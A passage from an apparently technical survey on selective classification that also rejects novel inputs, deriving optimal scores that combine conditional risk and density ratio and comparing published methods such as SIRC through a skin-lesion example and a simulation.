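$$r(x)+\frac{\alpha\,\phi_{\min}}{1-\alpha}\,g(x)<\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\nu\,\phi_{\min}}{1-\alpha}.$$

The threshold $\lambda$ is the value at which coverage equals $\phi_{\min}$, with random acceptance at the threshold if necessary. No selector with this coverage has a smaller $J$, by the same integral comparison that proves the Neyman-Pearson lemma. When $\alpha=1$, selective risk drops out and the score is $g(x)$ alone.

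The weight $\mu=\alpha\phi_{\min}/(1-\alpha)$ depends only on $\alpha$ and the coverage floor $\phi_{\min}$, both of which the user chooses. With a floor of 0.9, the weight is 0.1 for $\alpha=0.1$, 0.9 for $\alpha=0.5$, and 8.1 for $\alpha=0.9$. The coverage floor appears in the weight because selective risk is an average over accepted familiar inputs. At lower coverage, each wrong label raises that average more, so the conditional risk gets more weight relative to the density ratio.

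In the skin-lesion model, a weight of 0.9 gives scores of 0.11 for clear moles, 0.58 for dark lesions and 5.44 for pink nodules. Accepting only the moles and dark lesions gives a coverage of 0.85. To reach a coverage of 0.9, the selector must also accept a random third of the pink nodules. Selective risk is then 8.4% and the novel acceptance rate is 40%. The selector rejects pink nodules before dark lesions unless $\alpha$ is below about 0.065, in which case the order reverses.

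### A ceiling on novel acceptance

When novel acceptance has a ceiling instead of a place in the objective, a second multiplier takes over the role of $\alpha$. Scaling a selector down to the coverage floor cannot break the ceiling, because it only lowers $\rho$. The problem is therefore to minimise

$$\frac{1}{\phi_{\min}}\int p_I(x)\,r(x)\,c(x)\,dx$$

with coverage equal to $\phi_{\min}$ and $\rho(c)\le\rho_{\max}$. The Lagrangian adds $\omega\,(\rho(c)-\rho_{\max})$ with $\omega\ge0$, and comparing the contributions at a single input gives the score

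$$r(x)+\omega\,\phi_{\min}\,g(x).$$

This is how the Neyman-Pearson constraint enters the joint problem. On its own, a limit on one error rate leads to a threshold on $g(x)$. Combined with the aim of low selective risk, it adds a multiple of $g(x)$ to the conditional risk, and the size of the multiple depends on how hard the limit is to meet. If the selector with the lowest selective risk already satisfies the ceiling, $\omega$ is zero and Chow's rule is optimal. (The theorem in the 2023 paper prints the density ratio as $p_I(x)/p_I(x)$, a misprint for $p_O(x)/p_I(x)$.)

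The following table gives the optimal selector for the skin-lesion model with a coverage floor of 80%. It always accepts clear moles.

| Ceiling on novel acceptance | Dark lesions accepted | Pink nodules accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 67% | 2.3% |
| 40% | 31% | 36% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 54% | 13% | 5.9% |
| 9% | 67% | 0% | 6.8% |

Without a ceiling, the selector accepts 67% of novel inputs. As the ceiling drops below that, the selector must reject more pink nodules, which the classifier labels well when they are familiar, and accept more dark lesions, which the classifier often gets wrong. Each percentage-point reduction in novel acceptance adds 0.078 points to selective risk. That rate is $\omega$, and the weight on $g$ is $0.078\times0.8\approx0.062$.

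No selector can meet a ceiling below 9% at this coverage. *Constrained Binary Decision Making* (Průša and Franc, 2024) checks whether two limits are compatible by finding the lowest novel acceptance rate possible at the required coverage. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the density-ratio test attains this rate. The limits are compatible if and only if the rate is no higher than the ceiling. A user can also read compatible pairs off the ROC curve of the density ratio.

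### Limits that depend on the novelty share

The coverage floor applies only to familiar inputs and the ceiling on novel acceptance only to novel ones, so the optimal selector stays optimal if novel inputs become more common. A precision floor or a rejection budget depends on both groups together, so the optimal selector can change with the share of novel inputs.

For precision, rearranging the definition gives

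$$\kappa(c)\ge\kappa_{\min}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{\rho(c)}{\phi(c)}\le\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{1-\kappa_{\min}}{\kappa_{\min}}.$$

Scaling a selector changes neither $R_S$ nor the ratio $\rho/\phi$, so coverage can again equal $\phi_{\min}$. The minimum precision then limits the share of novel inputs the model may accept, and the score has the same form as before. However, this limit falls as $\pi$ rises. Suppose the clinic wants 80% coverage and 95% precision. If 10% of photographs are novel, the model may accept 38% of the novel ones. If 25% are novel, it may accept only 13%, and if more than about 32% are novel, no selector meets both requirements. If only 1% are novel, the precision requirement has no effect, because the model could accept every novel photograph and still satisfy it.

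For the rejection budget, let $C$ be the coverage of an optimal selector. Holding coverage at $C$ makes the objective linear, and a multiplier $\nu\ge0$ on the budget gives the score

$$r(x)+\frac{C\,(\alpha-\nu\pi)}{1-\alpha}\,g(x).$$

Neither $C$ nor $\nu$ is known in advance, since both depend on the distributions. Franc and colleagues count this against the formulation because the weight has no explicit formula, and finding it means solving an optimisation problem that requires data known to be novel. The term $\nu\pi$ is subtracted because accepting a novel input saves an appointment, just as accepting a familiar one does. If $\alpha$ is very small, the weight can be negative. The selector then prefers novel inputs to familiar ones with the same conditional risk, because accepting novel inputs uses no appointments and adds nothing to selective risk.

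Suppose the clinic can refer 200 patients in every 1,000, $\alpha=0.5$, and 10% of photographs are novel. The optimal selector refers 200 of the 225 patients with pink nodules, and the model labels everyone else, including 20 of the 100 patients with novel photographs. If the novelty share doubles, 300 patients have pink nodules but the clinic can still refer only 200, so the model labels 80 of the 200 novel photographs.

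A coverage floor would have the opposite effect. If the clinic had fixed coverage at the initial 87%, the selector would keep accepting 20% of novel photographs, but it would refer 267 patients per 1,000 after the change. A rise in the novelty share therefore either increases the dermatologists' workload or leaves more patients with a wrong label, depending on which quantity the clinic limits.

### Random acceptance at ties

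The priced rule never needs to choose at random, but a rule that must meet a limit sometimes does. In the weighted-sum example, rejecting either doubtful kind reduces coverage to 85% or less, so a deterministic selector can reach 90% only by accepting everything, including every novel input, which gives an objective of 0.54. Accepting only a third of the pink nodules, chosen at random, reduces the objective to 0.24.

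In that problem, a single acceptance probability for all tied inputs is enough, but tied inputs may need different probabilities when both coverage and novel acceptance are limited. Under the 20% ceiling, dark lesions and pink nodules both score 0.41, exactly at the threshold, but the optimal selector accepts 54% of the dark lesions and 13% of the pink nodules. Accepting a third of each would also give 80% coverage, but it would raise the novel acceptance rate to 38%.

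The 2023 paper shows that when all inputs tie, an optimal selector accepts inputs whose density ratio lies between two values, rejects those outside that range, and chooses at random only at the two end values. For a finite set of possible inputs, a linear program finds the acceptance probabilities, with one unknown $c(x)$ for each input, so the three kinds of skin photograph give a program with three unknowns.

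When inputs vary continuously, as the outputs of a neural network usually do, an exact tie has probability zero except in unusual cases. Without ties, a deterministic threshold on $r(x)+\mu g(x)$ is optimal. Ties matter more for coarse data, such as answers to a short questionnaire, because many people give identical responses. A hospital that refuses to treat identical patients differently must accept coverage slightly different from what it specified.

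### The prices that limits imply

All four problems lead to a threshold $\lambda$ on a score $r(x)+\mu g(x)$, which is also the form of the priced rule. So when $\lambda$ is positive and $\mu$ is not negative, a selector chosen to meet limits is optimal for a certain set of losses. Matching the terms gives a loss of $\varepsilon_1=\lambda$ for rejecting a familiar input and an extra loss of

$$\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_3=\mu\,\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

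for labelling a novel one.

With a coverage floor of 80% and a ceiling of 20%, $\lambda$ is 0.41 and $\mu$ is 0.062. At a novelty share of 10%, the clinic is behaving as though a referral were 0.41 times as bad as a misdiagnosis, and labelling a novel lesion were worse than referring it by 0.56 of a misdiagnosis. These figures are plausible, but the clinic might be surprised that it treats labelling a novel lesion as less serious than an ordinary misdiagnosis.

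The weighted-sum example has a threshold of 5.44, so it is optimal only under a much stranger assumption, that an unnecessary referral is more than five times as bad as a misdiagnosis. The threshold is this high because the 90% coverage floor forces the selector to accept some pink nodules, however dangerous they are. Calculating the implied losses is a useful check on limits chosen because they are round numbers.

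Because the formula does not contain $\pi$, the losses it implies change with the novelty share, which was also a drawback of the constants $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$. At 90% coverage, $\alpha=0.5$ makes each novel mistake count as much as 8 familiar ones if 10% of photographs are novel, and as much as 89 if 1% are. A clinic that cares about the total number of wrong diagnoses should therefore still estimate $\pi$.

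### A general theorem

The Lagrangian argument proves that a threshold rule is optimal if some $\lambda$ and $\mu$ make it satisfy the limits. It leaves open whether such values always exist, especially when the distributions mix continuous and discrete parts. Průša and Franc settled this for a broader class of yes-or-no decisions. They wanted a tool for new formulations because earlier ones had taken so long to solve. By their account, the problem of minimising selective risk at a fixed coverage was solved 14 years after it was stated.

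Let $f_0$, $f_1$ and $f_2$ be any non-negative functions with finite integrals, and consider

$$\min_c\int f_0(x)\,c(x)\,dx\quad\text{subject to}\quad\int f_1(x)\,c(x)\,dx\ge\delta,\quad\int f_2(x)\,c(x)\,dx\le\sigma.$$

The functions need not be continuous or differentiable. The theorem states that for every optimal selector there are real numbers $\lambda$ and $\mu$ such that the selector accepts $x$ when

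$$\frac{f_0(x)}{f_1(x)}+\mu\,\frac{f_2(x)}{f_1(x)}<\lambda$$

and rejects it when the left-hand side is larger than $\lambda$, apart from a set of inputs too small to affect the integrals. Where $f_1(x)=0$, accepting does nothing to satisfy the floor, so rejection is always safe.

Choosing $f_0=p_I r$, $f_1=p_I$ and $f_2=p_O$ gives the score $r(x)+\mu g(x)$, while $f_0=p_O$, $f_1=p_I$ and $f_2=0$ gives the density-ratio test. Problems whose objective includes $R_S$ fit the theorem after the scaling step. Průša and Franc also cover the reverse problem of maximising coverage under a limit on selective risk. They fix coverage at its maximum and then minimise selective risk, which reduces the problem to the same form.

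The proof is geometric and plots each input as a point with $g(x)$ on one axis and $r(x)$ on the other. It shows that a straight line separates the points an optimal selector accepts from those it rejects. If no line did, some exchange between accepted and rejected inputs would improve the selector. In the simplest case, an accepted input has both a higher conditional risk and a higher density ratio than a rejected one. Swapping equal amounts of familiar probability between them keeps coverage the same and reduces both selective risk and novel acceptance.

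Other exchanges involve three inputs. Suppose a selector accepts input D from the previous section, with $r=0.15$ and $g=1$, but rejects one input with $r=0.2$ and $g=0$ and another with $r=0$ and $g=1.8$. Neither rejected input is better than D in both respects, but an equal mixture of the two is, with an average risk of 0.10 and an average density ratio of 0.9. Rejecting a little of D and accepting the mixture in its place improves the selector, so the original was not optimal. Průša and Franc list the arrangements of points that allow such exchanges and show that ruling them all out leaves a straight line as the boundary between accepted and rejected inputs. The optimal score is a sum rather than, for example, a product because averages over groups of inputs combine linearly.

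The theorem allows one floor and one ceiling, but a hospital might want separate ceilings for several kinds of novel input, such as 5% for unfamiliar cancers and 50% for photographs of clothing. For a finite set of inputs, standard linear programming gives a score with a density ratio and a weight for each ceiling. According to Průša and Franc, whether the same holds for arbitrary inputs was an open problem in 2024, because the number of arrangements to rule out grows quickly.

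### Limits on both errors between two known classes

Statisticians have also used abstention to meet two error limits when every input belongs to one of two known classes. If the classes overlap heavily, a classifier that must label everything may be unable to keep both error rates low. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava, 2024) and *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) study the rule that abstains least while limiting the error rate within each class, measured only among the members of the class that receive a label. Rava and Gang prove that an optimal rule compares the ratio of the two class densities with two thresholds. It assigns one class above the upper threshold and the other below the lower one, abstains in between, and may have to choose at random when the ratio equals a threshold.

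Ndaoud and colleagues set the thresholds from observed error rates, which does not guarantee that the limits hold on future data. Rava and Gang's procedure keeps both error rates within their limits simultaneously with a probability the user chooses, even if the underlying score is inaccurate. They tested it on data about reoffending, with a limit of 25% on each error. A standard method that labelled everyone kept one error rate below the limit but left the other well above it. When the classifier could abstain, both rates were typically below 25%.

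Neither paper includes a novel class. The score compares the two known classes only with each other, so an input that belongs to neither can have an extreme ratio and receive a label. Limiting how often novel inputs are accepted would require another term containing $p_O(x)$.

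## Whether a single score can be optimal: counterexamples and a simulation

Every optimal rule so far compares one number, $r(x)+\mu\,g(x)$, with a threshold. If the user knows the weight $\mu$ in advance, no other score does better than this number. However, developers of novelty detectors usually fix the score first and leave each user to choose a threshold. In general, no single score is optimal for all users when their costs differ.

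### Scores fixed before the costs are known

Suppose one input has $(r,g)=(0.3,0)$, so it is certainly familiar but hard to label, and another has $(0,0.5)$, so it is easy to label if familiar but may be novel. The first scores 0.3 at both $\mu=0.2$ and $\mu=1$, while the second's score rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The first is therefore the worse risk at $\mu=0.2$ and the second at $\mu=1$, with the order changing at $\mu=0.6$.

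Suppose one hospital has $\mu=0.2$ and a rejection cost of 0.2, while another has $\mu=1$ and a rejection cost of 0.4. The first should reject only the ambiguous input, and the second should reject only the possibly novel one. No fixed score can produce both results, because moving its threshold only adds or removes accepted inputs in a fixed order. If the score ranks the ambiguous input as riskier, every threshold that accepts the ambiguous input also accepts the possibly novel one.

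The same conflict arises for any two inputs where the first has the higher conditional risk and the second has the higher density ratio. Their order changes at

$$\mu=\frac{r_1-r_2}{g_2-g_1}.$$

For dark lesions and pink nodules, this is $0.36/5.8\approx0.062$, the weight at which the two tied under the 20% ceiling on novel acceptance.

Franc and colleagues (2023) call existing detectors single-score methods and propose double-score methods, which output one score for misclassification and one for novelty. The user then chooses the weight and the threshold. Xia and Bouganis had already noticed a practical sign of the problem with single scores when they found that the best detector depended on the share of novel inputs, the relative penalties for the two failures and the source of the novel images.

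### When one score is enough

If $g$ is an increasing function of $r$, then so is $r+\mu g$ for every $\mu\ge0$, and ranking inputs by $r$ alone is optimal whatever the costs. This condition would hold if novel inputs fell mainly where the known classes overlap, as a leopard might for a classifier of lions and tigers. The condition depends on which novel inputs arrive, so training a better classifier cannot guarantee it. The skin-lesion model violates it because pink nodules have a low conditional risk but the highest density ratio.

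One score also suffices in the two extreme cases already described, where only one failure matters: $r$ for misclassification and $g$ for novelty.

A less obvious case is a user who knows the rejection cost $\varepsilon_1$ but not how common novel inputs will be. For an input with $r(x)<\varepsilon_1$, the optimal rule accepts when

$$\frac{g(x)}{\varepsilon_1-r(x)}\le\frac{1}{\mu}.$$

The left-hand side does not contain the novelty share $\pi$, so this score ranks inputs correctly at every value of $\pi$. Inputs with $r(x)>\varepsilon_1$ are always rejected. With $\varepsilon_1=0.2$, inputs A, B and D from the earlier four-input example score 3.3, 13.3 and 20. As the novelty share rises, the rule rejects D first, then B, then A, as before. Moving the threshold on this score can correct a wrong novelty share, which is not possible with a threshold on $r+\mu g$. However, a user with a different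 rejection cost needs a different score.

The remaining case is the one in which both failures cost 1 and every rejection costs $c$, whether the input is familiar or novel. As noted earlier, the optimal rule is then Chow's rule applied to $\eta+(1-\eta)r$, the probability of a failure of either kind, where $\eta$ is the probability that $x$ is novel. In terms of the odds of novelty, $o(x)=\pi g(x)/(1-\pi)$, this probability is

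$$e(x)=\frac{r(x)+o(x)}{1+o(x)}.$$

The weight $\mu=(1-c)\,\pi/(1-\pi)$ changes with $c$, but the score $e(x)$ does not, so every user with these losses and the same novelty share can use it.

Researchers often try to separate uncertainty caused by overlapping classes from uncertainty caused by unfamiliar inputs. Xia and Bouganis suggest that mixing them may do no harm because the classifier should reject both, and this case supports their argument. The argument holds if the two failures are equally bad and every rejection carries the same penalty. But their loss function lets the failures differ, assigning a loss of $\beta$ to a wrong label on a familiar input and $1-\beta$ to any label on a novel one. At a novelty share of 10%, dark lesions are the worse risk when $\beta$ is above about 0.51, and pink nodules are when it is below.

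The ranking of B, C and D also depends on the cost of rejecting a novel input. When that cost is zero, their scores are 0.272, 0.250 and 0.261. When it equals the cost of rejecting a familiar input, their failure probabilities are 0.223, 0.250 and 0.235, which reverses the order.

Plotting $r$ against $g$ explains all these cases. For each set of costs, a straight line separates accepted inputs from rejected ones, and one score can serve several users if their lines do not cross in the region where inputs lie. Users with the same $\mu$ have parallel lines, while users with the same $\varepsilon_1$ have lines that meet at $g=0$, on the edge of the graph. If both failures cost 1 and all rejections cost $c$, the lines meet at a negative value of $g$, where no input can lie. The two hospitals' lines cross at $(r,g)=(0.15,0.25)$, with inputs on every side of that point.

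### The density of correct cases over wrong ones

The likelihood-ratio test of Heng and Soh uses a single score for all kinds of input. It accepts an input $x$ when $p_c(x)/p_w(x)$ is high, where $p_c(x)$ is the density of inputs the classifier labels correctly and $p_w(x)$ is the density of those it labels wrongly.

For the result to cover novel inputs, $p_w$ must include every novel input, since any label for it is wrong. In a mixture of familiar and novel inputs, the two densities are then proportional to

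$$p_c(x)\propto(1-\pi)\,p_I(x)\,(1-r(x)),\qquad p_w(x)\propto(1-\pi)\,p_I(x)\,r(x)+\pi\,p_O(x).$$

Dividing the second by the first gives

$$\frac{p_w(x)}{p_c(x)}\propto\frac{r(x)+o(x)}{1-r(x)}=\frac{e(x)}{1-e(x)}.$$

This rises with $e(x)$, so Heng and Soh's optimal score ranks inputs by the probability of failure, as in the last case above. If $p_w$ includes only errors on familiar classes, $o(x)$ disappears and the score reduces to Chow's rule. In the clinic, where 10% of inputs are novel, leaving out the novel inputs lowers the estimated failure probability of a pink nodule from 0.42 to 0.04.

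Heng and Soh consider it an advantage that their framework does not treat familiar and shifted inputs separately. This is simpler, but it means that accepting one novel input always counts as much as mislabelling one familiar input, and $\pi$ determines how much each group contributes to $p_w$. A hospital that wants to accept at most 20% of novel inputs cannot express that limit with $p_c/p_w$ alone. It would have to give novel inputs more weight in $p_w$, which requires treating them separately from familiar ones.

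Their theory also gives conditions under which common scores are optimal. Softmax confidence is optimal if it equals the probability that the predicted label is correct at every input in use. When inputs may be novel, that probability is $(1-\eta(x))(1-r(x))$. A three-class model always has a softmax confidence of at least 1/3, so the condition fails at any input that is more than two-thirds likely to be novel.

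The condition is also stronger than the usual form of calibration, which requires only that confidence match accuracy on average over inputs with the same confidence. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.8 on two equally common kinds of input, and labels 70% of one and 90% of the other correctly. It is calibrated on average, but the user cannot tell from its confidence which kind to reject first.

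Heng and Soh therefore also derived scores from distances between a network's internal features. One score compares an input's distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among correctly labelled training examples with its distance to the $k$-th nearest among wrongly labelled ones. In $d$ dimensions, a nearest-neighbour estimate of density is proportional to $k/(N u^d)$, where $N$ is the number of examples and $u$ is the distance. The difference between the logarithms of the two distances so estimates $\log(p_c/p_w)$, up to a constant and a scale factor. They proved that this score becomes optimal as both sets of examples grow, with $k$ growing more slowly.

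The proof assumes that the wrongly labelled examples have the same distribution as the errors the classifier makes in deployment. Training data from known classes contain no novel inputs, so this assumption fails when novel inputs arrive. For example, a Merkel cell carcinoma that looks like a basal cell carcinoma lies close to correctly labelled examples and gets a high score. An input far from all the training data is almost equally distant from the correctly and wrongly labelled examples, so its score is close to zero, no matter how common such inputs are among novel ones.

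Heng and Soh also recommend adding two scores, but their proof that the sum is optimal has a gap. They assume that the combined densities are products of the individual ones, and they replace each score with the logarithm of its own likelihood ratio. This replacement is harmless for a single score because it keeps the inputs in the same order, but it can change their order when scores are added. Suppose two scores have likelihood ratios of 1 and 5 on one input and 2 and 3 on another. The first input has the larger sum of ratios, 6 against 5, but the second has the larger sum of logarithms, 1.79 against 1.61.

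The same caution applies to $r+\mu g$. A novelty detector that outputs $\log g$ has the same ROC curve as one that outputs $g$, because detecting novel inputs requires only a correct ranking. But adding a multiple of $\log g$ to $r$ does not generally give the optimal rule, because combining the two scores also requires $g$ on the right scale.

### What softmax confidence leaves out

Narasimhan and colleagues showed why softmax confidence can fail even when its probabilities are exact. They considered a problem in which inputs in use belong to several known classes or one unknown class, and training data come only from the known ones. Let $q_y(x)$ be the probability of class $y$ in use and $\eta(x)$ the probability of the unknown class. A perfect classifier trained on the known classes outputs

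$$p_I(y\mid x)=\frac{q_y(x)}{1-\eta(x)}.$$

Dividing by $1-\eta(x)$ makes the probabilities of the known classes add up to one and removes the information about the unknown class. The photographs below illustrate the effect, with Merkel cell carcinoma as the unknown class.

| Photograph | Mole | Melanoma | Basal cell carcinoma | Merkel cell carcinoma | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
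| P | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Q | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| R | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.96 |

The classifier gives Q and R the same output, although Q has a 50% chance of being a Merkel cell carcinoma and R has no chance of being one. No score calculated from the softmax probabilities, such as entropy or the gap between the two largest probabilities, can separate them.

Photographs P and Q have the same probability of basal cell carcinoma in deployment, 0.48. In Q, nearly all the remaining probability belongs to the unknown class rather than the other known classes, which makes its softmax confidence twice that of P. A threshold on confidence therefore rejects P before Q, although a novelty detector should reject Q first.

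Lemma 3.2 of the paper states this reversal in general. It assumes that only the detection of novel inputs matters, so that $c_{\text{in}}+c_{\text{out}}=1$. The optimal rule then rejects when

$$\eta(x)>t,\qquad t=\frac{c_{\text{in}}\,\pi}{c_{\text{in}}\,\pi+c_{\text{out}}\,(1-\pi)},$$

which is the density-ratio test in another form. Because softmax confidence is the largest $q_y(x)$ divided by $1-\eta(x)$, this is equivalent to rejecting when

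$$\max_y p_I(y\mid x)>\frac{\max_y q_y(x)}{1-t},$$

where both maxima are over the known classes. The optimal rule rejects inputs whose confidence is above a threshold, while the usual method rejects those below one. With $t=0.3$, the threshold is 0.69 for P and Q and 1.37 for R, so the rule rejects only Q. This does not mean that high confidence is a sign of novelty, because the threshold differs between inputs and depends on probabilities the classifier never learns.

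In Example 3.3, the known classes are equally probable at every input. With three known classes, softmax confidence is always 1/3, so any threshold either accepts every input or rejects every input. The optimal decision depends on $\eta(x)$, which can take any value.

Lemma 3.4 uses this example to show that every threshold on softmax confidence disagrees with the optimal rule on some distribution. The printed proof swaps the words for accepting and rejecting. It also gives every input the same probability of being novel and treats $t$ as fixed, although $t$ depends on the novelty share.

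Suppose half of all inputs have a 1% chance of being novel, the other half have a 99% chance, and the known classes are equally probable for every input. With $c_{\text{in}}=c_{\text{out}}=0.5$, the optimal rule rejects the second half and has an expected loss of 0.01. Softmax confidence is the same for every input, so a threshold on it must accept or reject them all, and its loss is 0.5 either way. As the two chances approach 0% and 100%, the optimal loss approaches zero while the threshold's loss stays at 0.5. In this sense, decisions based on softmax confidence can be arbitrarily bad, as Narasimhan and colleagues claim.

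Narasimhan and colleagues add that the network's largest raw output, before conversion into probabilities, can also fail because it contains no information about the distribution of novel inputs. These results show only that failure is possible. A real network may spread its probabilities more evenly on strange images than on familiar ones, and they call softmax confidence a remarkably effective baseline for novelty detection.

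### SIRC's multiplicative rule

Xia and Bouganis wanted to add information about novelty without losing softmax confidence's ability to find misclassifications. Their method, Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), combines two confidence scores:

$$C=-\big(S_1^{\max}-S_1\big)\Big(1+e^{-b(S_2-a)}\Big).$$

$S_1$ is softmax confidence or negative softmax entropy, and $S_1^{\max}$ is the highest value it can take. $S_2$ is a score that is lower for novel inputs, such as the sum of the absolute values of the network's internal features. Xia and Bouganis assume that $S_2$ does not help separate correct labels from wrong ones among familiar inputs, but does contain information about novelty that $S_1$ lacks.

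In the original paper, the selector accepts an input when $C$ is high. The 2024 paper by Franc and colleagues prints the same formula but accepts low values, which would accept the least confident predictions first. This appears to be a slip in the notation. With softmax confidence as $S_1$, reversing the sign gives a score for which high values favour rejection:

$$-C=\hat r(x)\,\big(1+G(x)\big)=\hat r(x)+\hat r(x)\,G(x),\qquad G(x)=e^{-b(S_2(x)-a)},$$

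where $\hat r(x)$ is one minus softmax confidence. The optimal score is $r(x)+\mu\,g(x)$. SIRC therefore has the right first term, but its weight on novelty is the estimated conditional risk instead of a constant. When softmax confidence is 1, this weight is zero and the input gets the best possible score however novel it is.

Suppose both scores are ideal, so $\hat r=r$ and $G$ rises with $g$. SIRC always ranks an input with $(r,g)=(0,5)$ ahead of one with $(0.1,0)$ for acceptance. At a novelty share of 10%, the first has a 36% chance of being novel and the second has a 10% chance of getting a wrong label. With the clinic's losses, their optimal scores are 0.56 and 0.10, so the model should reject the first and accept the second.

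The usual settings are those of Xia and Bouganis, who set $a$ three standard deviations below the mean of $S_2$ on familiar data and $b$ to one divided by the standard deviation. The multiplier $1+G$ is then 1.05 for an input at the mean, 2 at three standard deviations below it and 21 at six. An input with a softmax confidence of 0.60 and an $S_2$ at the mean scores 0.42. For an input with a confidence of 0.96 to score as high, its $S_2$ must be 5.3 standard deviations below the mean. With a confidence of 0.9999, it must be 11.3 below.

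Replacing SIRC's multiplier $1+G$ with another function $m(g)$ does not solve the problem. To match the optimal boundary $r=\lambda-\mu g$, the product $(\lambda-\mu g)\,m(g)$ would have to be constant along it, so $m(g)$ would have to be proportional to $1/(\lambda-\mu g)$, which depends on the threshold $\lambda$. A given $m$ can therefore match this boundary at one threshold, but not at several. Narasimhan and colleagues also note that the optimal rule does not have SIRC's form, either for their objective or for the one Xia and Bouganis set out to minimise.

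Xia and Bouganis did not use a sum because, when they added a multiple of $S_2$ to softmax confidence, the straight boundary lost much of the ability to separate correct from wrong labels. They also rejected the plain product $S_1S_2$, because adding a constant to $S_2$ changes the product completely. Their finding about sums does not contradict the theorem, which concerns the density ratio and not a raw feature score.

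Suppose $S_2$ is the logarithm of $p_I(x)/p_O(x)$, so that $g=e^{-S_2}$. The optimal score is then $1-S_1+\mu e^{-S_2}$, whose boundary is curved when plotted against $S_1$ and $S_2$. Where $S_2$ is high, the last term is close to zero and the score depends almost entirely on softmax confidence, which is the behaviour Xia and Bouganis wanted. SIRC behaves the same way there and differs mainly for inputs that combine high confidence with strong signs of novelty. It can still do well if few novel inputs are of that kind.

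### A simulation with one input variable

Franc and colleagues (2023) illustrated the difference between using one score and using two with a small simulation. The input is a single number $x$. Three known classes have normal distributions with means of $-1$, 1 and 3, each with a variance of 1, and make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the known inputs. Novel inputs make up a quarter of all inputs and have a normal distribution with a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.2, so they fall within the range of the third class.

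All four methods use the Bayes classifier and have access to the exact $r$ and $g$. They must accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of novel ones. The paper reports the following results, where AUROC is the area under the ROC curve (1 for perfect separation of familiar from novel inputs and 0.5 for chance).

| Score | Selective risk | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| $g$ alone | 0.157 | 0.88 |
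| $r+0.2g$ | 0.143 | 0.86 |
| $r$ alone | cannot meet the limits | 0.76 |
| $r+\mu g$ with $\mu$ chosen to suit the limits | 0.133 | 0.88 |

Of the scores that meet the limits, the one with the best AUROC among the first three has the highest selective risk. When the paper replaces the ceiling on novel acceptance with a 90% floor on precision, selective risk is unchanged for the two fixed scores that met the ceiling but falls to 0.129 for the method with a free weight. At 70% coverage, this floor allows a novel acceptance rate of 23% instead of 20%, and only the method with a free weight can accept more novel inputs in order to reject more ambiguous ones.

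Two points illustrate the reason for the advantage. The densities as printed give $r=0.433$ and $g=0.43$ at $x=2$, near the boundary between the second and third classes, and $r=0.092$ and $g=5.07$ at $x=3$. A selector based on $r$ therefore rejects $x=2$ first, while one based on $g$ rejects $x=3$ first. The sum switches from the first order to the second when the weight on $g$ rises above about 0.073.

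However, the published risks do not follow from these densities. A direct calculation gives an error rate of 0.205 when the classifier labels every familiar input. Using $g$ alone raises the rate to about 0.23, because $g$ rejects inputs near $x=3$ that the classifier usually labels correctly. The published 0.157 is lower than both. The AUROC for $r$ should be about 0.36 rather than 0.76, which makes it worse than chance.

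Moving the novel cluster to a mean of 2 resolves the discrepancy. The three selective risks are then 0.16, 0.14 and 0.13, which match the published figures to two decimal places, and the AUROC for $r$ is 0.76. The printed mean is therefore probably a mistake. The values of $r$ and $g$ for both versions are:

| $x$ | $r(x)$ | $g(x)$, novel mean 3 | $g(x)$, novel mean 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
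| 2 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 5.23 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 5.07 | 0.42 |

With the cluster at 2, both scores rank $x=2$ as riskier than $x=3$, but their rankings conflict over $x=0$, which is on the boundary between the first two classes. A rule that uses only $g$ accepts inputs near 0 and mislabels about half of them. A rule that uses only $r$ rejects inputs near both boundaries, and at 70% coverage it cannot reject enough of those near 2 to keep novel acceptance below 20%. Combining the scores with a suitable weight gives a rule that rejects most of the inputs near 2 and uses its remaining rejections near 0.

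Two scores also do better with the densities as printed, where the lowest selective risk within the limits is about 0.19, compared with 0.23 for $g$ alone. A method that can choose any weight cannot do worse than the other three, because it can also choose their weights. The simulation measures the advantage in only one example, and a different arrangement of classes could make it larger or remove it.

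Because the simulation uses exact densities, it cannot show whether the advantage remains when $r$ and $g$ are estimated. The two versions of the cluster suggest how much estimation error could matter. A selector designed for novel inputs centred at 2 rejects most inputs between about 1.3 and 2.5 and accepts 20% of the novel ones. If the novel inputs are centred at 3 instead, the same selector accepts almost 90% of them. Its selective risk does not change, so the labels of accepted familiar inputs would not reveal the error.

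## What cannot be learned from familiar data alone

Training a selector on familiar data alone risks the kind of hidden failure seen in the simulation. Labelled familiar examples are enough to estimate $r(x)$ and $p_I(x)$, but they provide no information about $p_O(x)$, which the optimal score also requires. In 2024, Franc and colleagues stated a theorem that no algorithm can make up for this missing information without an assumption about the distributions.

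### PAC learnability

The theorem uses a standard definition of learnability, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learnability. An ordinary classification problem is PAC learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, can meet any positive tolerance and probability of failure the user chooses. For a tolerance of 0.01 and a 5% probability of failure, the algorithm must have at least a 95% chance of finding a classifier whose error rate is within 0.01 of the best in its class. The number of examples can depend on these two choices but not on the distribution, which the algorithm doesn't know. Ordinary classification meets this standard if the class of classifiers has a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

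Franc and colleagues extend the definition to the weighted-sum problem, which minimises $J=(1-\alpha)R_S+\alpha\rho$ subject to a coverage floor $\phi_{\min}$. From $m$ labelled familiar examples, an algorithm produces a selective classifier $(h_m,c_m)$. For any tolerances $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ and any failure probability $\delta$, there must be a sample size beyond which, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

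$$J(h_m,c_m)-J(h^*,c^*)\le\tau_1\quad\text{and}\quad\phi(c_m)\ge\phi_{\min}-\tau_2,$$

where $(h^*,c^*)$ is optimal. One sample size has to work for every $p_I$, every $p_O$ and every novelty share. According to their Theorem 3, no class of selective classifiers that contains two different selectors is learnable in this sense.

### Two clinics with the same training data

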